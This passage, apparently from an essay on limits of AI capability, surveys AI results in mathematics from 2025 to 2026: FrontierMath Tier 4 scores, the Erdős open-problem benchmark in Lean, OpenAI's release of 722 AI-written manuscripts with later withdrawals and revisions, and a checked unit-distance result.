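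Faster computers help with the limit that Brcic and Yampolskiy call intractability, where a solution exists but takes too much time or memory to find. They could also help forecast a chaotic system, but only until errors in the data matter more than errors in the calculation.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have recently improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems.

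| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Set of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first figure comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the next two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last is in a table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, whose text rounds it to 98%.

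The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found faults in some of the original problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to systems-analysis.ru, two of these are public and the main scores use only the private ones, so 97.6% would mean 40 out of 41.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier set, with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's comparison doesn't cover Astra.

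Tier 4 problems are difficult, but mathematicians had already solved all of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested models on 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

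On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

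OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

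By late November, only about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how often it succeeds.

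Even a proof that Lean accepts may be of little interest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had been formally verified.

A better-checked result concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found better ones. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

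This result is stronger evidence against the fourth premise than any benchmark score, because it shows that people had not reached the limit of what can be proved about a problem they had studied for decades. The rise in Tier 4 scores shows that the models of July 2025 were far below any limit on problems of that kind. It doesn't show where the limit is, since no model can score above 100%. It is also little evidence about fields such as medicine, where researchers need new experiments and no program can check an answer in minutes.

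None of these results contradicts Gödel's theorems. Lean accepts only proofs that follow from its axioms and the rules of its logic, so a model that finds such proofs faster doesn't change which statements the axioms can prove.

Astra's low score on the Erdős problems isn't evidence of a formal limit either, because a system with a larger budget or a better model might solve many more. No system could get full marks if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove one of the 68 conjectures, but nobody knows whether that is true of any of them.
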